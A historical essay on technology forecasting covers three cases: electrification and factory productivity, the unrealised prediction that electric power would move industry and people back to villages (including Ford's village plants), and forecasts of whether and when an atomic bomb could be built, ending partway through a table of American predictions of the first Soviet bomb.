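David and Wright think the surge in productivity had two main causes, electricity and expensive labour. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices in general, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright point out that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a cause that affected nearly all of manufacturing. Electricity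 and higher wages both did, so this evidence can't distinguish between their effects. Their better evidence for electricity is that output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most.

Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general productivity bonus. Even among British industries in the early 1930s, the correlation between electricity use and output per worker was moderate at best. This is strong evidence against a rule that productivity jumps some decades after a country electrifies. It is weaker evidence against David and Wright, who argue that America in the 1920s had an unusual combination of cheap power, new investment and rising wages. But an explanation that needs all those conditions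 is hard to refute and would have been of little use to a forecaster.

Two recent studies use more detailed data. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, followed industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. They asked whether industries that had used a lot of power before electrification pulled ahead of other industries by more in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, where electricity was cheaper. This comparison removes anything that affected a whole industry or a whole county. Nearness to a plant raised output per worker in a power-hungry industry by about 4 percent by 1900, relative to an industry that used little power, and by about 11 percent by 1920. (The power-hungry industry is at the 75th percentile of energy use and the other at the 25th.)

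On this evidence, Fiszbein and colleagues argue that the main obstacle was the price or absence of electricity, rather than the need to reorganize factories. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the affected industries were using more capital per worker and a smaller share of craftsmen. When the researchers compared industries nationally, without regard to location, the gains appeared only in 1930, because places without cheap power outweighed those with it. This is a good explanation of why national figures show a long delay. The gain by 1900 is less certain than the later ones, because the main measure of access is based on a 1912 map of power plants. When only the plants that existed in 1900 are counted, the results are much noisier but still show a gain by 1920.

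Damron studied reports from 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, when the share of mills with electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Damron compared each mill with itself before and after it electrified, so that lasting differences in how well mills were run would not be mistaken for effects of electricity. Electrifying raised output per worker by about 10 percent and total factor productivity by about 9 percent. Among 1,140 factories in other industries that Damron could trace from 1915 to 1920, it raised output per worker by about 25 percent. Crocker's 1901 figure of 20 to 30 percent was about right for those industries but two to three times the gain in cotton.

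Mills that ran entirely on electricity were about 11 percent more productive per worker than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water had almost no advantage. Damron takes this as support for David's view that old equipment limited the gains. The support is indirect, because the reports don't describe factory layouts, and a mill that ran entirely on electricity could still have used many shafts. Damron infers the importance of reorganization mostly by ruling out other explanations. The extra machinery and power per worker explain little of the gain, and electrified mills did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth.

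Neither study can show how much of the national surge in productivity came from electricity, because each compares some factories or counties with others and so misses anything that raised productivity everywhere. Damron's figure for cotton suggests the share was modest. If every factory in the country had gained 9 percent, all of it in the 1920s, the gain would have been only 0.9 percent a year. New factories designed around electric power may have gained much more, but a comparison of the same mills before and after electrification excludes them.

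In both studies, access to power partly determined how quickly factories adopted electricity. Other North Carolina factories were more likely to have electricity if they were within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. Damron also finds that mills with steam engines switched sooner than those with water power, which was already cheap to run. An engineer in 1901 would have been right to believe Crocker's figures, but to predict when the national gain would come, he would also have had to predict how fast transmission lines would spread, and probably a world war and a change in immigration law.

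## The expected return from cities to electrified villages

With electric motors, machines no longer had to be driven from a line shaft, and many people expected that factories would no longer have to be in cities either. They argued that steam had concentrated machines in big factories and workers in crowded towns because its power could not be carried far from the engine. Wires could carry electric power almost anywhere, so factories would move to the countryside and people would follow. This forecast was most popular in the early 1920s, but it is about as old as long-distance power transmission.

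Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, made this forecast in his *Letter to Eduard Bernstein, February 27, 1883*, which appeared in print in 1925. The French engineer Marcel Deprez had recently sent high-voltage current along a telegraph wire, and Engels concluded that industry would escape nearly all local limits. He thought towns might benefit first, but that in the end transmission would inevitably be "the most powerful of levers in eliminating the antithesis between town and country".

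In *Small Industries and Industrial Villages (Continued)*, a chapter of *Fields, Factories and Workshops*, the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin wanted people to divide their time between farm and workshop. He wrote that steam and machinery had broken the old link between the two. He wanted villages to have their own machines and small factories rather than return to handwork. He thought electricity made this practical, because a central station could supply many small motors and so cancel the cost advantage of one big engine. He pointed to Switzerland, where waterfalls already powered workshops in people's houses. Ironworks, mines and shipyards would still need large workforces in one place, but Kropotkin expected the rest of industry to scatter "as soon as a reorganization of our present conditions is possible", by which he meant workers running industry for themselves.

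Gifford Pinchot's Giant Power plan was much more specific. As governor of Pennsylvania, he obtained $35,000 for a survey of the state's electricity supply and appointed Morris Cooke, a former director of public works in Philadelphia, to lead it. Cooke's staff took much of their technical data from Ontario, where a public commission had been supplying cheap power (Sholdice 2014, *It is the finest piece of government work that I know of*). They proposed very large power stations beside the coal mines, trunk lines across the state, branch lines to farms, and lower prices, especially for small customers. When Pinchot presented the plan to the legislature in 1925, he promised better pay and more leisure for every worker. He also warned that a private monopoly, an "evil spider", would control the network unless the public strictly regulated or owned it.

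Joseph Hart, a professor and an editor of the social-science magazine *The Survey*, called steam the "great centralizer" but expected electricity to return people to small communities and the natural world. The historian Thomas Hughes reports in *Invention & Technology* that Hart, too, thought this impossible without public control of electric power.

The writer Lewis Mumford made the fullest version of the forecast in *Technics and Civilization* (1934). He argued that once each machine had its own motor, small automated plants could spread across the countryside, and farm families might even make parts at home. He credited Kropotkin with seeing this first. In a passage that the anarchist think tank C4SS quotes, Mumford says that a power network put the small community technically on a par with the big city. He also expected industrial leadership to pass from the coal countries to places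 rich in water power, including Asia, Africa and South America. Asia became the world's largest manufacturing region, but China, its biggest producer, industrialized mainly on coal, and neither Africa nor South America took the lead.

### Electricity and socialism

Other forecasters expected electricity to change who owned industry. Charles Steinmetz fled Germany in 1888 as a young socialist and became a leading engineer at General Electric. According to *Networked socialism* (Levy, 2016), he reasoned that because nobody could store electricity efficiently, its producers and users had to coordinate from moment to moment. He expected this to force them to cooperate as networks grew, and thought that with state regulation the big corporations would become socialist ones.

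He was right that large networks need central coordination, but in the United States private companies did most of the coordinating and remained private. Pinchot had expected the same growing networks to produce a monopoly, and in H. G. Wells's novel *When the Sleeper Wakes* a technical elite uses them to oppress everyone else. The need for coordination was compatible with all three forecasts, so no one could have predicted from it who would end up in control.

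Lenin announced in November 1920 that "Communism is equal to Soviet power plus the electrification of the entire country". He called the electrification plan "our second Party program", according to Schivelbusch (2006), in *The Force*, and said that an electrified Russia would become a model for socialism in Europe and Asia. Russia had little electricity at the time. According to a Bolshevik government report cited in *Electric Origins*, Soviet Russia had 220 power stations in 1919 and the United States had 5,221. Americans used about 500 kilowatt-hours per person and Russians used 16.

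The Soviet Union built the power stations, and by the 1960s only the United States generated more electricity. Lenin's claim that Russian industry could not progress without electricity holds up well, but his equation of communism with Soviet power plus electrification failed. The country had both for decades, never reached communism by its own party's definition, and broke up in 1991. Electrification also did little to close the gap between town and village. Levy reports that planners gave priority to big industry and sidelined proposals for small rural networks.

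### Ford's village factories

Henry Ford could test the forecast with his own money. He began buying land for what he called Village Industries in 1918, and The Henry Ford's *Research Guide*, compiled by the museum that holds his papers, lists 20 plants, most of them within 50 miles of his huge River Rouge works near Detroit. One, at Macon, never opened. These were the first six, with the workforces that Hughes gives for about 1924:

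| Plant | Opened | Main product in the 1920s | Workers, about 1924 | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northville | 1920 | Engine valves | 350 | 1981 |
| Nankin Mills | 1921 | Screws and carburetor parts | 17 | 1947 |
| Phoenix | 1922 | Generator parts | 150, all women | 1947 |
| Plymouth | 1923 | Taps and dies | 25 | 1947 |
| Flat Rock | 1923 | Head and tail lamps | Not given | 1950 |
| Waterford | 1925 | Precision gauges | Not given | 1954 |

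Another thirteen plants opened between 1932 and 1944, making parts such as ignition coils, horns and cigar lighters. Ford also repaired schools and waterworks in the villages, and hired only people who had lived there for at least six months.

Henry Ford expected the big factories to shrink as the villages grew. According to Invention & Technology, he thought that no single factory should need more than 1,000 workers, and he predicted that only one or two major processes would stay at Highland Park, his main plant in Detroit. Highland Park did lose most of its work, but that work went to the Rouge, which employed roughly 100,000 people at its peak. The historians Allan Nevins and Frank Ernest Hill, quoted in American Heritage's *ford past*, called the village plants a "trivial activity" that employed fewer than 4,000. Ford was still going over a list of 212 more possible sites in 1938.

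Ford claimed that the villages produced parts more cheaply than Highland Park. Hughes thinks they would probably have shown a loss if Ford had counted unused property and unfinished projects. The plants had no budgets, so, as Nevins and Hill put it, "We can only guess at their gains and losses". The Henry Ford museum concludes that the plants were never as profitable or efficient as Ford had intended.

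The plan to combine farming with factory work failed more clearly. Ford let workers leave for planting and harvest, but the factories were often busiest in spring and autumn too, and many workers preferred to have only one job. The company stopped giving regular summer leave in 1928, and by 1944 it gave no farm leave. Ford's grandson, Henry Ford II, took over the struggling company in 1945 and began to close operations that performed badly. Ten of the nineteen plants shut in 1946 or 1947.

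Ford's scheme was a favourable test of the forecast in some ways, since the villages had a guaranteed customer in the Rouge and a rich owner who wanted them to succeed. But it did not test whether transmission lines would scatter industry, because Ford put his plants beside streams and generated power on the spot. "Streams are better transmission lines than wires," he said. Besides wanting to revive village life, he found small workforces less prone to labour agitation, and *Recasting the Machine Age*, a history of the scheme, suggests that he spent so much on it partly to keep unions out of his company.

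Ford also had a larger version in mind. In 1921 and 1922 he offered to lease an unfinished government dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, for a hundred years and build a chain of electrified towns along the Tennessee River. He said that if the project were carried out unselfishly, hundreds of similar ones would follow "in no time", but the government rejected his offer.

### What came true

Pinchot correctly forecast that electricity would enter every part of daily life, but most American farms did not have it until the 1940s. In 1930 only about 10 percent of farms had electric service, compared with about 85 percent of other homes. Private utilities saw little profit in building long lines to scattered customers. In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration, with Cooke as its first head, to lend money for the lines. About a third of farms had electricity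 by 1940, more than three-quarters by 1950, and nearly all by the end of the 1950s.

Pinchot had also told the legislature that electricity would help with cooking, milking, cutting feed and sawing wood, and it did. It made the work lighter, but it less clearly brought the promised leisure. Time-use surveys found that full-time American housewives did about as many hours of housework in the 1960s as in the 1920s, partly because standards of cleanliness rose.

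The return to the villages did not happen. The census classed 51 percent of Americans as urban in 1920, 74 percent in 1970 and 80 percent in 2020. That measure is crude, since for most of the period it included towns of only 2,500 people, a size Ford might have favoured. But the share living in metropolitan areas, meaning large cities and their suburbs, also rose, from 28 percent in 1910 to 80 percent in 2000. Meanwhile, as farms were getting electricity, the number of people living on them fell from about 30 million in 1930 to under 10 million in 1970. Milking machines, electric pumps and above all tractors relieved farm labour by letting fewer people do the same work, which made a return to the land less likely.

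### Why the cities stayed

Hughes blames the forecasters' technological determinism. He argues that they predicted orderly technical advances to which society would conform, when they should have tried to predict "messy social changes to which technology would have to conform". This criticism fits Engels, who thought the outcome inevitable, better than it fits the Americans. Pinchot and Hart said that the result would depend on who controlled the electric power, and Hughes writes that Mumford was not a simple determinist.

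They made the narrower mistake of overrating how much the location of industry depended on power. Transmission lines let a manufacturer choose a site without worrying about fuel, but this was no reason to prefer a village to a city, and the lines could carry power into cities as easily as out of them. Engineers in California used some of the most advanced lines in the country to bring electricity from remote areas to growing cities.

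Kropotkin had already found that small workshops rarely failed because of the cost of power. Cutlers in Sheffield worked in tiny shops and rented power from a central engine. If one big firm took over all the workshops, he thought, its production costs might even rise, but it would still make more money because it could buy iron and coal more cheaply and sell knives more easily. Kropotkin expected cooperatives to give small producers the same advantages in buying and selling, and better transport to make a city location less valuable. Where these changes were not enough, cheap power would remove one of the village's disadvantages but not the one he considered most important.

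Hughes's other explanation is that people with a stake in cities and large factories adapted electricity to their own ends. Lifts and indoor lighting made tall buildings practical, street lamps lit the spaces between them, and electric railways brought in workers from farther away. This explanation is more convincing because each of these inventions made crowded land more useful to its owners. It also doesn't depend on those owners having resisted decentralization, which at least one powerful businessman supported. Samuel Insull ran a group of private utilities of the kind Pinchot feared, yet in *Decentralization of Industry Would Be of Great Benefit to the Nation* he complained about the massing of people in large centres and saw "no apparent reason" why specialized manufacturing should cost more in the country. He may have wanted rural factories as customers. But thousands of builders and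 employers separately decided that the city suited them, and their decisions had more effect than his opinion.

One could object that the reformers' forecast was conditional and its condition was never met. Opponents in the Pennsylvania legislature blocked Giant Power, and Pinchot recalled in *Public Utilities* in 1931 that the public had been "little informed and less interested" when he presented the plan. On this reading, the forecast was never tested, like James Gordon's prediction that manual labour would end if Tesla's experiments succeeded.

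That defence is fair to Hart and Kropotkin, who asked for deep changes in society that no country made, but it helps Pinchot less. His trunk lines would have carried power from the western coalfields to the state's crowded, industrial east, so even if Pennsylvania had built everything he asked for, much of the electricity would have gone to cities. Other governments also adopted large parts of the programme. Ontario had a public power commission from 1906, and the urban share of its population rose from just over half in 1911 to about four-fifths in 1971. The Soviet state owned its whole network, and the urban share there rose from 18 percent in 1926 to 56 percent in 1970. These places differed from Pennsylvania in many ways, and their cities might have grown even faster without cheap rural power. But public control and rural lines were not enough to reverse the movement to cities.

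The forecast may also have come partly true in another way. Mumford expected the car, the telephone and the radio to work alongside electric power in spreading people out, and they did. About 15 percent of Americans lived in suburbs in 1940 and 50 percent in 2000. Detroit, the city Ford most wanted to break up, grew from almost a million people in 1920 to 1.85 million in 1950, then shrank to fewer than 650,000 by 2020. Factories spread out too, partly because the single-storey buildings that suited electric motors needed a lot of land.

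The prediction deserves some credit as a forecast of density. People and factories did move away from crowded centres, and electricity helped, starting with the electric streetcars that carried commuters to new suburbs from the 1890s. But the share of Americans living in central cities rose from 21 percent in 1910 to about 30 percent in 2000. Much of suburban growth came from people leaving the countryside, the opposite of what the reformers predicted. Suburban residents rarely combined farming with factory work, and many commuted to the city. Mumford has the best claim to partial success, because he cited cars as well as electricity. Ford's cars did far more to spread Americans out than his villages did, but his prediction about farm work and village factories fails even as a forecast of density.

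## Whether an atomic bomb could be made, 1903 to 1945

The first people to forecast atomic energy knew only that the energy existed, whereas those who forecast electrified villages could already see motors and power lines at work. At McGill University in Montreal, Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy discovered that the radioactive element thorium was turning into other elements. By the spring of 1903 they had concluded that ordinary atoms probably held as much energy as radioactive ones, according to *From Alchemy to Atomic War* (Sclove, 1989).

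Soddy's *Interpretation of Radium* (1909), which began as public lectures, says that a small bottle holding a pound of uranium oxide contains as much energy as 900 tons of coal. Splitting every uranium atom in the bottle, a process nobody then knew about, would release as much energy as about 1,100 tons. Soddy was thinking of radioactive decay, which takes billions of years to release its energy, and nobody could speed it up. He had little doubt that science would one day do so, but he gave no date and admitted that "we have no hint of how even to begin the quest". People did learn to release the energy in uranium, as Soddy expected, but bombs and reactors do it by fission rather than by speeding up decay.

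H. G. Wells dedicated his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) to Soddy's book. In the novel, a scientist learns to control atomic energy in 1933, industry adopts it, and in the late 1950s aeroplanes drop "atomic bombs" on more than 200 cities. Wells was right that an aeroplane could carry a bomb able to wreck a city, and that the bomb would leave radioactivity behind. His bombs also contained an artificial heavy element, as did the plutonium bomb the Americans dropped on Nagasaki.

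But Wells was wrong about how the bomb would behave. Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) explains that he took over Soddy's idea of faster decay. His bombs kept exploding like volcanoes and made the ground uninhabitable for decades. A real one releases its energy in about a millionth of a second, and people soon rebuilt Hiroshima. Wells also expected atomic industry to come well before atomic war. His date of 1933 was luck, because nothing in the physics of 1914 pointed to it.

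### Rutherford and Szilard in 1933

In September 1933, Rutherford said that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists at the time transformed atoms by firing particles at them, and nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. That was a good reason to dismiss the methods of 1933, but his remark covered every possible method.

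Rutherford may not have believed his own remark. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, cites evidence that he privately told a minister at the War Office of "a strong hunch" that nuclear energy might one day be decisive in war. If he didn't believe the remark, it is poor evidence of what he could foresee, though it still misled anyone who relied on it.

Szilard's answer was the chain reaction. If a neutron split an atom and the atom released two neutrons, those two could split two more atoms, releasing four neutrons, and so on. He saw at once what this might mean for war, partly because he had read Wells's novel the year before. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau independently had the same idea in 1934 but attached little importance to it.

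Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, and most physicists ignored the idea. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, explains that the patent depended on a reaction nobody had observed. Szilard imagined something like artificial radioactivity, not the splitting of a heavy nucleus, and he wanted to start his search with iridium, which is 15 places before uranium in the periodic table. The patent also relied on clusters of neutrons that turned out not to be stable. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought the idea workable. In effect, Szilard made a correct conditional forecast, that a bomb might be possible if such a reaction existed, but he had no evidence that one did.

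### Fission and critical mass

Hahn and Strassmann found the missing reaction in an experiment at the end of 1938. When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split into two pieces of similar size. This reaction, called fission, releases a large amount of energy and an average of about 2.5 neutrons. If each fission leads to two more, about 81 doublings are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

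There are two obstacles to making a bomb from uranium. The first is that only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which splits readily. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. The two are chemically identical, so separating them is slow and expensive. The second obstacle is that neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium. A small lump loses so many that the chain reaction dies out, but a larger lump has less surface for its volume and loses a smaller share. The critical mass is the amount at which fission produces just enough neutrons to replace those that are lost.

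Within about a week of the news of fission becoming public in January 1939, Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie had each thought of a chain reaction. Fermi gave it a ten percent chance and wanted to play it down. Szilard later recalled that they both thought they were being conservative, Fermi by assuming that nothing so dramatic would happen and Szilard by assuming that it would and taking precautions. Much of the uncertainty behind Fermi's figure soon disappeared. In April Joliot-Curie's team published a measurement of 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too high, but the true number was also enough for a chain reaction.

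The main doubt was now whether anyone could collect enough uranium-235. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had identified it as the kind of uranium that splits readily, said in 1939 that nobody could do it without turning the United States "into one huge factory". The Manhattan Project, as the American bomb programme became known, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, or 0.2 percent of the workforce, and spent 0.4 percent of national output that year. When Bohr saw the project, he joked that he had been right. Separation did need a vast industrial effort, but it took a far smaller share of the economy than he had suggested.

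Whether his doubt was reasonable depended on the critical mass. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons if a surrounding layer reflected neutrons back. Perrin was calculating for ordinary uranium, although Ord describes this as a figure for uranium-235. If a bomb had needed 13 tons of pure uranium-235, the plants the Americans had built by 1945 would have taken more than 40 years to produce that much.

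### The estimates of 1940 and 1941

Early in 1940 Otto Frisch, a refugee physicist at the University of Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235. Peierls had already published a formula for the critical mass but, according to Reed's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), had put no numbers into it because nobody knew them well enough. The two men then guessed the numbers and got a critical mass of "something like a pound or two", rather than tons.

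The memorandum that Frisch and Peierls (1940) sent to the British government shows how they calculated the critical mass. The critical radius is about 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. That distance is inversely proportional to the cross-section, which measures how large a target each nucleus presents. They assumed a cross-section of 10⁻²³ square centimetres, which gave a distance of 2.6 centimetres, a critical radius of 2.1 centimetres and a critical mass of 600 grams. The modern value is about 46 kilograms. Reed attributes the error to their overestimate of the cross-section. Since mass grows with the cube of the radius, a cross-section four times too large makes the critical mass 64 times too small.

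Frisch and Peierls's most important point was that a bomb needed fast neutrons. Other physicists had planned to slow the neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 more easily. Frisch and Peierls calculated that slowing them would take so long that the bomb would break apart after releasing little more energy than ordinary explosives. With fast neutrons and pure uranium-235, the number of neutrons would grow 2.7-fold every four billionths of a second, so the reaction could run through a kilogram in about a quarter of a millionth of a second. Ord reports that the American programme had not considered using fast neutrons until the British explained the idea in 1941.

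The memorandum by Frisch and Peierls led Britain to set up the MAUD Committee (1941), which began "with more skepticism than belief" and concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was practicable. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences (1941) agreed that November. The table compares these forecasts with the two bombs of 1945. The energy figure for Frisch and Peierls comes from their worked example of a 4.7-kilogram bomb.

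| Forecast or bomb | Material in one bomb | Power, in tons of TNT | Cost of plant | First bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | About 5 kg of uranium-235 | About 9,600 | Not given | Not given |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | 11 kg of uranium-235 | 1,800 in destructive effect | £5 million ($20 million) | End of 1943 |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg of uranium-235 | 300 per kg in energy, 30 per kg in destructive effect | $50 to $100 million | Late 1944 to late 1945 |
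| Hiroshima bomb | 64 kg of uranium, including about 51 kg of uranium-235 | About 13,000 | At least $870 million | August 1945 |
| Nagasaki bomb | About 6 kg of plutonium | About 21,000 | Roughly a third as much | Test in July 1945, use in August |

### Which errors mattered

Frisch and Peierls made two large errors that nearly cancelled out. The Hiroshima bomb contained about ten times as much uranium-235 as they thought a bomb needed, but each kilogram released only as much energy as about 250 tons of explosive, where they had expected about 2,000. Their estimate of the total energy was therefore only about a quarter too low. How close they came depends partly on which of their figures is used, since their non-technical summary for officials gives only 1,000 tons of dynamite.

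The MAUD Committee came closer on the energy from each kilogram but expected to need too little uranium, so the bomb it predicted had about a seventh of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Ord credits the committee with predicting 3,600 tons of TNT, which is probably its figure for the energy released, since the main text of its report gives 1,800 tons for the destructive effect. The committee also expected the firing mechanism to weigh no more than a ton, while the complete Hiroshima bomb weighed more than four tons.

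The committee's forecast of cost was far worse, and nothing offset the error. It planned a plant that would make a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. By the end of the war the American plants were making about 0.8 kilograms a day, but they had cost more than 40 times the forecast. Because each bomb needed more than four times as much uranium-235 as expected, the plants could supply only one bomb every two months, instead of the three a month the committee had expected.

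The National Academy's committee was most accurate about the date and the amount of material needed, though its range of 2 to 100 kilograms was so wide that it was likely to be right. It explained that nobody could narrow the range much until someone had separated enough uranium-235 to measure its cross-section for fast neutrons. It was also nearly right about the energy per kilogram, but it assumed that such a fast explosion would waste nine-tenths of its destructive power as heat. This was much too pessimistic, because about half the energy of a fission bomb goes into the blast.

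The decision to build a bomb depended on the estimate of critical mass, which only had to be right to within a factor of a hundred or so. A rich country could make a bomb during the war if it needed kilograms of material, but no country could if it needed tons. The American committee wrote that the exact figure within its range was not "of major importance", partly because a larger bomb would also do more damage. The error in the cost estimate mattered less than its size suggests. Ord calculates that the whole American programme cost $1.83 billion, about nine days of the country's war spending.

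The low estimates of critical mass may even have helped the bomb effort. Frisch and Peierls described a plant with 100,000 separating tubes that would make 100 grams a day. At that rate, the 5 kilograms for their proposed bomb would have taken 50 days, but the 51 kilograms in the Hiroshima bomb would have taken about 17 months. If they had started with the correct critical mass, they might have been less alarmed and officials less interested.

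American opinion changed because of the British figures. *Report of the Uranium Committee*, written in May 1941 by the physicist Arthur Compton's committee, had put radioactive poisons first in its list of military uses. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the government's uranium committee, filed the MAUD report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, who ran the physics department in Birmingham, flew over to find out why nobody had answered, and persuaded leading American scientists to act. According to the US Department of Energy's history at OSTI, Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, then asked Compton's committee to look specifically at the critical mass and the destructive power. That request led to the November report.

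By late 1942 Bush was forecasting a cost of $400 million and the first bombs around the start of 1945. The project cost about five times that, and the first test came in July 1945. Wellerstein thinks the accuracy of the timing forecast was something of a coincidence, since the project did not go as Bush had planned. The cost forecasts improved steadily, from less than a fortieth of the actual cost in July 1941 to about a fifth at the end of 1942.

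### What Szilard's foresight achieved

Katja Grace also wrote a longer study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group concerned with risks from AI, to find out whether he had foreseen nuclear weapons years ahead and reduced the danger. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report* (2015), Szilard was right that neutrons could sustain a chain reaction, that a bomb based on one would be thousands of times as powerful as any then in use, and that such weapons could matter greatly in the conflict with Germany.

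Szilard's actions had much less effect. Grace couldn't establish whether he meant the patent to keep the idea secret or to interest the military, but finds that it did neither. Wellerstein believes he wanted the attention of the British authorities. In 1939 Szilard persuaded many physicists in the United States, Britain and Denmark to hold back results on chain reactions. Joliot-Curie refused, and Grace concludes that Joliot-Curie's publication prompted several governments to start weapons programmes. She thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, though it fell far behind for other reasons.

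The best case for secrecy involves graphite, which slows neutrons and so makes a reactor possible. A reactor can turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite worked well. The Germans had measured it wrongly and relied instead on heavy water from Norway, where the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the supply. Ord thinks Szilard's intervention is probably why the Germans didn't use graphite. But Ord also notes that Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in a leading American journal in 1940. The Germans apparently didn't notice it, so they might have missed Fermi's paper too.

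Szilard's famous letter to Roosevelt, which Einstein signed, led to the uranium committee. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come any later without the letter, because the push to build one came from Britain. He gives Szilard more credit for getting physicists used to secrecy, which the government later made compulsory.

### Ord's lessons from the bomb

Ord, who studied the bomb as a guide to later technologies, puts more weight on wrong assumptions that nobody rechecked than on hard problems. The Americans assumed that a bomb would use slow neutrons. British and German scientists both mismeasured graphite, and the Americans corrected the British. Soviet physicists considered only reactors in which the uranium was evenly mixed with the graphite or heavy water. They calculated that these would not work with natural uranium, and wrongly concluded that no reactor would. After spies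 told them in 1943 that Western scientists were using natural uranium, they almost immediately found the better design, with lumps of uranium spaced out in a lattice.

The feasibility of a bomb was itself a valuable secret. Governments that did not know whether success would take years or decades risked spending a fortune for nothing, until the bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt for everyone.

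Another of Ord's lessons is to pursue several routes at once. The Americans worked on uranium and plutonium bombs in parallel and dropped them three days apart, which Ord takes as a sign of very accurate timetabling. The three-day gap overstates how closely the projects' timing matched, because the first plutonium bomb had exploded in a test three weeks before Hiroshima. Still, both projects finished that summer despite facing quite different problems.

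The scientists also had to forecast whether a bomb might destroy the world by accident. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that its heat could set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Further calculations convinced Teller and his colleagues that this could not happen, and they were right. Ord is uneasy about how they reached that answer, since secrecy ruled out outside review. An oversight like the one American scientists made in 1954 could have been fatal in 1942. Despite having far more experience by then, they predicted that a hydrogen bomb would yield 5 megatons and got three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing.

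### The dispute over expert failure

Ord had already used Rutherford and Fermi in *The Precipice* to argue that confident dismissals by eminent scientists are a reason to doubt that a technology will arrive, but not a reason "to bet our lives" that it won't. Yudkowsky adds that nearly everyone outside the project was even more surprised than the physicists. Most people learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

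In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird agrees with much of this but thinks the examples are weak support for it. Besides his objections to the Rutherford and Fermi stories, he points out that the surprise at Hiroshima was due in large part to wartime secrecy. Even Harry Truman did not know about the bomb while he was vice-president. Another common example is Wilbur Wright's prediction, two years before he flew, that people would not fly for 50 years. The only evidence for it is Wright's own recollection in 1908, and he may have said it in momentary frustration.

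Aird's best argument is that someone who searches the whole history of technology for experts' mistakes will find four good examples whether experts are right 99 percent of the time or 1 percent. The four cases therefore show that experts can be badly wrong, but are almost no evidence of how often they are. Aird also suspects that if clear failures were common, Ord and Yudkowsky would not both have used the same doubtful examples.

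As one commenter replied, even a ten percent estimate shows that in early 1939, only four years before his reactor ran, Fermi lacked most of the information he needed. Most of that information arrived over the next two years, and expert opinion changed with it. The written assessments of 1940 and 1941 are a better sample than famous remarks, because governments used them at the time and nobody selected them afterwards for being wrong. In these assessments, experts' views depended on which calculation they had done. Those who had worked out what fast neutrons would do in pure uranium-235 correctly thought a bomb feasible. Many of the doubters had considered only slow neutrons or natural uranium, and their conclusions about those were often correct.

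An official would have found this hard to use in the spring of 1941. The American doubters were at least as eminent as Frisch and Peierls, the two refugees in Birmingham, and British security rules barred the pair from sitting on the committee that was checking their idea.

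## How soon and how widely the bomb would spread

After Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could be built, American officials wanted to know how soon the Soviet Union would have one, which called for a timing forecast. By the late 1950s they also wanted to know how many other countries would follow, which called for an adoption forecast. Most officials expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, and the numbers in the best-known warnings about other countries were far too high. Forecasts about individual countries were often much more accurate.

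### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collects American forecasts from the four years before the test. This should have been a relatively easy technology forecast, because it concerned one country and one device, and some of the forecasters had already built that device.

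| Date | Forecaster | Time to a Soviet bomb | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | 3 years for the science; 5 for the industry with a major effort, or 7 to 10 at a peacetime pace | 1950 to 1955 |
| October 1945 | Groves | 5 to 20 years | 1950 to 1965 |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years if the work was secret, probably nearer 20 | 1960 to 1965 |
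| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | Perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years | 1951 |
| April 1948 | Robert Oppenheimer | Not "for a long time to come" | None given |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton | At least 4 years, and perhaps not before 1970 | 1952 or later |
| September 1948 | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950 to 1953 |
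| November 1948 | William Laurence, journalist | About 4 years | 1952 |

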